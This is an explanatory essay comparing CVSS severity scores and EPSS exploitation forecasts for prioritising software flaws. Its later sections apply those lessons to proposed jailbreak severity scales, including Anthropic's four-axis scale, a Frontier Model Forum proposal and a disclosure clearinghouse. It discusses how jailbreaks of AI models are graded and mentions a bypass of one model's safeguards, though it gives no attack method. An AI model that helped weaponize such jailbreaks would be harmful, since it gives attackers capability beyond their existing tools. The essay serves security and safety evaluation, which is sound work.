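The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how bad a software flaw could be, on a scale from 0 to 10. An assessor answers fixed questions about what an attacker needs, such as an account on the system or a mistake by a user, and about how much an attack would expose, alter or disable. A formula turns the answers into a score. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server typically scores 9.8. The widely published base score describes only the flaw, so it stays the same when somebody releases a program that exploits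 it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes both EPSS and CVSS, and updates the EPSS scores daily. EPSS uses a machine-learning model that learns from past attacks which features exploited flaws tend to have. The version Jacobs and colleagues describe uses 1,477 features, including the software's vendor, the flaw's age, mentions on social media, published attack code and the individual ratings used to calculate the CVSS score.

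Two flaws can have the same severity score but very different chances of being exploited. *The Knowing Machine*, by Empirical Security, which maintains EPSS, compares two flaws rated 9.8, one with a 97% chance of exploitation and the other with a 0.1% chance.

CVSS is closer to a general worst-case evaluation because it rates what an attack could do, regardless of who carries it out. EPSS accounts for real attackers, but only as a group.

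### A made-up list of 1,000 flaws

Jacobs and colleagues judge a rule for choosing flaws by two measures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{flaws flagged and exploited}}{\text{flaws exploited}}\qquad\quad \text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{flaws flagged and exploited}}{\text{flaws flagged}}$$

Low coverage means that the company leaves many attacked flaws open. Low efficiency means that it spends most of its time on flaws nobody attacks. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 40 of them next month. It could choose in several ways:

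| Rule | Flagged | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 at random | 150 | 6 | 15% | 4% |
| 150 most severe | 150 | 12 | 30% | 8% |
| 150 most likely to be exploited | 150 | 32 | 80% | 21% |
| Everything with a severity of 7 or more | 580 | 32 | 80% | 5.5% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 4% |

To reach 80% coverage with severity scores, the company must fix almost four times as many flaws as it would using forecasts. If two rules flag the same number of flaws on the same list, the one with 2.7 times the coverage also has 2.7 times the efficiency.

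Both measures count every exploited flaw equally, which somewhat understates the value of CVSS. A flaw with a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage has an expected cost of $100,000, while one with a 50% chance of causing $50,000 has an expected cost of $25,000. A company that prioritized by probability alone would fix the second flaw first, despite its lower expected cost.

### Severity scores and recorded attacks

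*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared the CVSS scores of 49,599 flaws with records from the antivirus company Symantec, which had seen attacks on 1,277 of them. About one in five of the attacked flaws scored below 6.

By their counts, fixing every flaw scored 6 or higher would have meant fixing 56% of all flaws, including 79% of those that were attacked. About 3.6% of the flaws fixed would have been ones that were attacked, compared with 2.6% if flaws were picked at random. A cut-off of 9 is more efficient, since it flags 14% of all flaws and 48% of the attacked ones.

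They then used a *case-control* method, which medical researchers use to test whether smoking is linked to lung cancer. They drew 400 random samples of flaws with impacts similar to those of the attacked flaws, and checked how often high-scoring and low-scoring flaws had been attacked. In a typical sample, attackers had used 5.0% of the flaws scored 6 or higher and 1.4% of the rest. The journal version, Allodi and Massacci (2014), concludes that choosing which flaws to fix just by their high CVSS scores is equivalent to choosing at random.

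That conclusion seems too harsh. Impact is one of the two main components of the CVSS score, so matching the samples on impact removes part of what the score measures. The comparison shows the score adds little once a company knows a flaw's impact. A company that knows only the score would still do better by starting with the flaws rated 9 or higher than by choosing at random.

Evidence of criminal interest in a flaw was a much better predictor of attacks. Allodi and Massacci collected 114 flaws that criminals could attack with kits sold on the black market. Symantec had seen attacks on about three-quarters of them, but these made up only about 6% of all attacked flaws. A company that fixed only the 114 would therefore have had excellent efficiency but very poor coverage.

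### EPSS and recorded attacks

Jacobs and colleagues tried to achieve both by combining many such clues. They trained the third version of EPSS on data up to October 2022, scored about 192,000 flaws as they stood on 1 December, and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days. Their attack records came from organisations that run sensors around the world. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 of the flaws in those 30 days.

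Fixing the 15% of flaws that each system ranked highest gave 33.5% coverage with CVSS and 90.4% with EPSS. Efficiency was 6.1% with CVSS and 24.1% with EPSS. EPSS did 2.7 times as well on coverage and four times as well on efficiency, a large advantage even by the smaller figure. The two ratios should be equal if both systems ranked the same flaws, so Jacobs and colleagues probably scored them on somewhat different sets. Many older flaws have no score under the current version of CVSS.

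The probabilities were also reasonably accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.0162. Giving every flaw a 4% chance, roughly the true average, would have produced a score of about 0.038.

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) set a harder test. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication and used each system to select 5% of the flaws. A selection counted as correct if the flaw entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, during the following 180 days. They excluded flaws already in the catalogue.

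| Test | Share flagged | CVSS coverage | EPSS coverage | CVSS efficiency | EPSS efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws, December 2022 | about 15% | 33.5% | 90.4% | 6.1% | 24.1% |
| Flaws published March to December 2025 | 5% | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0.26% | 0.83% |
| Flaws published January to March 2026 | 5% | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 0.53% | 0.40% |

EPSS did better on the 2025 flaws, but in both periods more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list. Its coverage was much lower both times than in 2022, partly because its list could include only 5% of the flaws instead of about 15%. The forecasts were also harder because the 2022 test included old flaws with well-known attack code, while this one covered only new flaws that had stayed out of the catalogue for a month. A security team deciding about last month's flaws faces a situation more like this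 test.

The CVSS results also depended on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places on the list. They gave those places to the flaws published first. A different choice could have produced between three and nine correct picks, still well below the 16 for EPSS. For early 2026 the range was one to five, so neither system was clearly better.

### Attacks that EPSS can't foresee

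EPSS can score only flaws that have a CVE number. A flaw that an attacker has found and kept secret has no CVE number, so EPSS can't forecast its exploitation.

A newly published flaw's score may rest on little evidence. Martinuz and Ceravolo follow one flaw published on 19 December 2025. Its estimated chance of exploitation under EPSS rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% by day 30, and the flaw entered the KEV catalogue in March. Meanwhile, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because an assessment from the US National Vulnerability Database replaced one from another organisation. A team working from the top 5% of flaws by severity would have dropped this one just as the danger was becoming clearer.

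EPSS also provides little information about an attack on one chosen target. Its training data come from sensors that mostly monitor internet-facing systems and recognise attacks somebody has already described. A spy who uses a flaw once, against one company, may leave no trace in that data. Jacobs and colleagues note that the sensors are less suited to detecting attacks on cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. Allodi and Massacci exclude targeted attacks from their conclusions. A bank worried about a particular gang would learn more from a threat-led test than from EPSS.

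EPSS estimates the chance that someone, anywhere in the world, will try to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt fails. Jacobs and colleagues suggest combining scores to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one flaw on a given machine. If a laptop has 50 flaws, each with a 1% chance, and the chances are independent, the combined figure is 39% ($1-0.99^{50}$). But this is the chance that someone will try to use at least one of those flaws somewhere, and the laptop's own risk is usually far lower. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS also leaves out an organisation's own defences and the damage an attack would do.

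### Forecasts when AI finds the flaws

In April 2026, CSO Online reported that security teams already had more software flaws than they could assess, and that Anthropic's Mythos had made the problem worse. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* quotes Anthropic's advice that companies first fix every flaw in the KEV catalogue, then every flaw above a chosen EPSS score. SecurityBrief reported that FIRST also recommended using EPSS and the catalogue, and warned that attackers might develop exploits faster.

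According to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*, some security leaders think EPSS is essential for handling large numbers of flaws, while others consider it obsolete because it relies on data that lag behind attackers.

The case for forecasts is strongest if AI finds many more flaws but attackers exploit about as many as before. In the made-up example, suppose the list grows to 2,000 flaws and attackers still exploit 40. A company that fixes everything rated 7 or higher would have to fix 1,160 flaws instead of 580 to cover the same 32 of the exploited flaws. Empirical Security makes this argument, though it sells services based on EPSS. The argument weakens if attackers use AI too and exploit more of what they find.

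Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts give some support to the critics. Of the 2025 flaws that entered the KEV catalogue within about seven months of publication, 70 (53%) were there by the end of the first week, 22 more by day 30, and 40 later. A forecast made after a week would have come too late for those 70. For flaws published in early 2026, the share listed within the first week was 61% (27 of 44). The increase could easily be chance, and the date of a listing isn't the date of the first attack. But in both periods, most of these flaws entered the catalogue before there was much time to collect evidence about them.

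A new version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from May, compared with 0.514 for the old version, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested the old version, so their results for early 2026 may underrate the new one. EPSS still can't score a flaw before anyone has reported it, so neither version would have scored the undocumented WordPress flaw that the activist used to attack websites.

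### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with partner companies. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
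- **Breadth**: how many kinds of target or task the method works on. A method that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization**: how little work and skill with language models it takes to turn the known method into a working attack.
- **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public method gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, gets 0.

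The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it.

If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same output would be rated CJS-0.

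This follows the reasoning Anthropic had used about Amazon's bypass of Fable 5, and it has two weaknesses. First, as in that case, a report that uses only easy examples could make a powerful method look harmless, and the method would then be rated CJS-0. Second, the baseline includes other companies' models. If three companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what the other two already offer. All three jailbreaks could therefore be rated harmless, even though fixing all three models would leave attackers worse off.

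### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares the system to CVSS and lists three criteria: capability gains, scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy.

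These criteria resemble Anthropic's first three axes. The clearest difference is that discoverability isn't a separate criterion. Unless ease of deployment includes how easily attackers can obtain a method, a jailbreak posted on social media could receive the same grade as one known only to the researcher who reported it. That would suit a developer who wants to know how badly a safeguard failed, but would be less useful for deciding which of two jailbreaks to fix first. Because the proposal comes from a body that represents several competing developers, it may be more likely to become a common standard than one company's draft.

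### Possible harm and likely attack

The criteria line up with the software scores roughly as follows:

| Question | Software flaws | Anthropic's scale | Forum's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm could an attacker do? | CVSS impact ratings | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gains, scope |
| How easily could someone attack? | CVSS exploitability ratings | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment |
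| How likely are attackers to use it soon? | EPSS | No separate axis | No separate criterion |

Experience with software flaws gives reason for caution about treating the axes in the second row as forecasts. CVSS's exploitability rating was also supposed to capture how likely an attack was. Allodi and Massacci found that almost all flaws scored between 8 and 10 on it, whether or not anyone had attacked them, so the rating barely helped to distinguish attacked flaws from the rest. Ease of weaponization could fail in the same way if nearly every jailbreak that researchers report is easy to use.

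Harm and likelihood aren't fully separate either, because attackers prefer flaws that are worth the effort. Flaws with medium difficulty and high impact made up 32.5% of all attacked flaws but only 7.7% of all known flaws. For easier flaws, impact mattered much less. If people who misuse AI behave similarly, capability gain should help predict which of the harder jailbreaks they use.

Discoverability looks the most promising as a forecast, since a flaw's presence in a criminal kit was the best predictor Allodi and Massacci had. But a jailbreak that a trusted researcher has kept secret scores 0, and it would get the maximum score if somebody leaked it the next day. Assessors would have to keep updating the score, as FIRST does with EPSS.

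Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for the same multiple of risk. If one point means three times the risk, two points mean nine times, whichever axis they come from. But nobody has shown that a point of discoverability matters as much as a point of capability gain. The first version of EPSS was a simple formula with 16 variables, whose weights its designers fitted to recorded attacks. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be

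$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1G+b_2B+b_3E+b_4D$$

where $p$ is the chance that somebody misuses the jailbreak within 30 days, and $G$, $B$, $E$ and $D$ are its scores on Anthropic's four axes. With enough recorded cases, researchers could estimate the weights $b_1$ to $b_4$. A weight near zero would mean that the axis doesn't help to predict misuse, though it might still help to predict the damage.

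### The missing record of misuse

To estimate those weights, researchers would need a list of known jailbreaks, including those nobody misused, with scores that assessors gave before they knew the outcome. They would also need to know which jailbreaks attackers used, when, and how much damage followed. Reports on banned accounts describe some attacks in detail, but they don't match each attack to a scored jailbreak.

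The scores would also have to be consistent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that most developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models by unpublished rules and have a reason to play them down. For software flaws, the choice of assessor can matter a lot. When Martinuz and Ceravolo disregarded CVSS scores from outside the US database, the number of correct picks for 2025 fell from five to one.

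Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, coordinate fixes, and publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. This would provide a list of known jailbreaks and more consistent scores. But the proposed statistics don't include how often attackers used each jailbreak, so they couldn't show whether the scores predict actual use. To provide that data, AI companies would have to search their logs for known jailbreaks and report what they found.

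Even then, the record would grow slowly. 0DIN's counts for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 add up to 221 jailbreaks, some of which may be duplicates. If attackers used 5% of them, roughly the share of software flaws that attackers use, there would be 11 cases. Martinuz and Ceravolo also had 11 cases for early 2026, too few to tell which of two systems was better. Companies would need to pool their data, probably over several years.

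Differences in how flaws are fixed would further complicate the comparison. Software flaws stay open for months because every customer has to install the repair, so attackers have time to show which flaws they want by exploiting them. An AI company can block a jailbreak for all its users at once, and may do so in response to a high score before anyone misuses the method. Jailbreaks of downloadable models stay open much longer, but nobody has logs of what people do with those models on their own computers.
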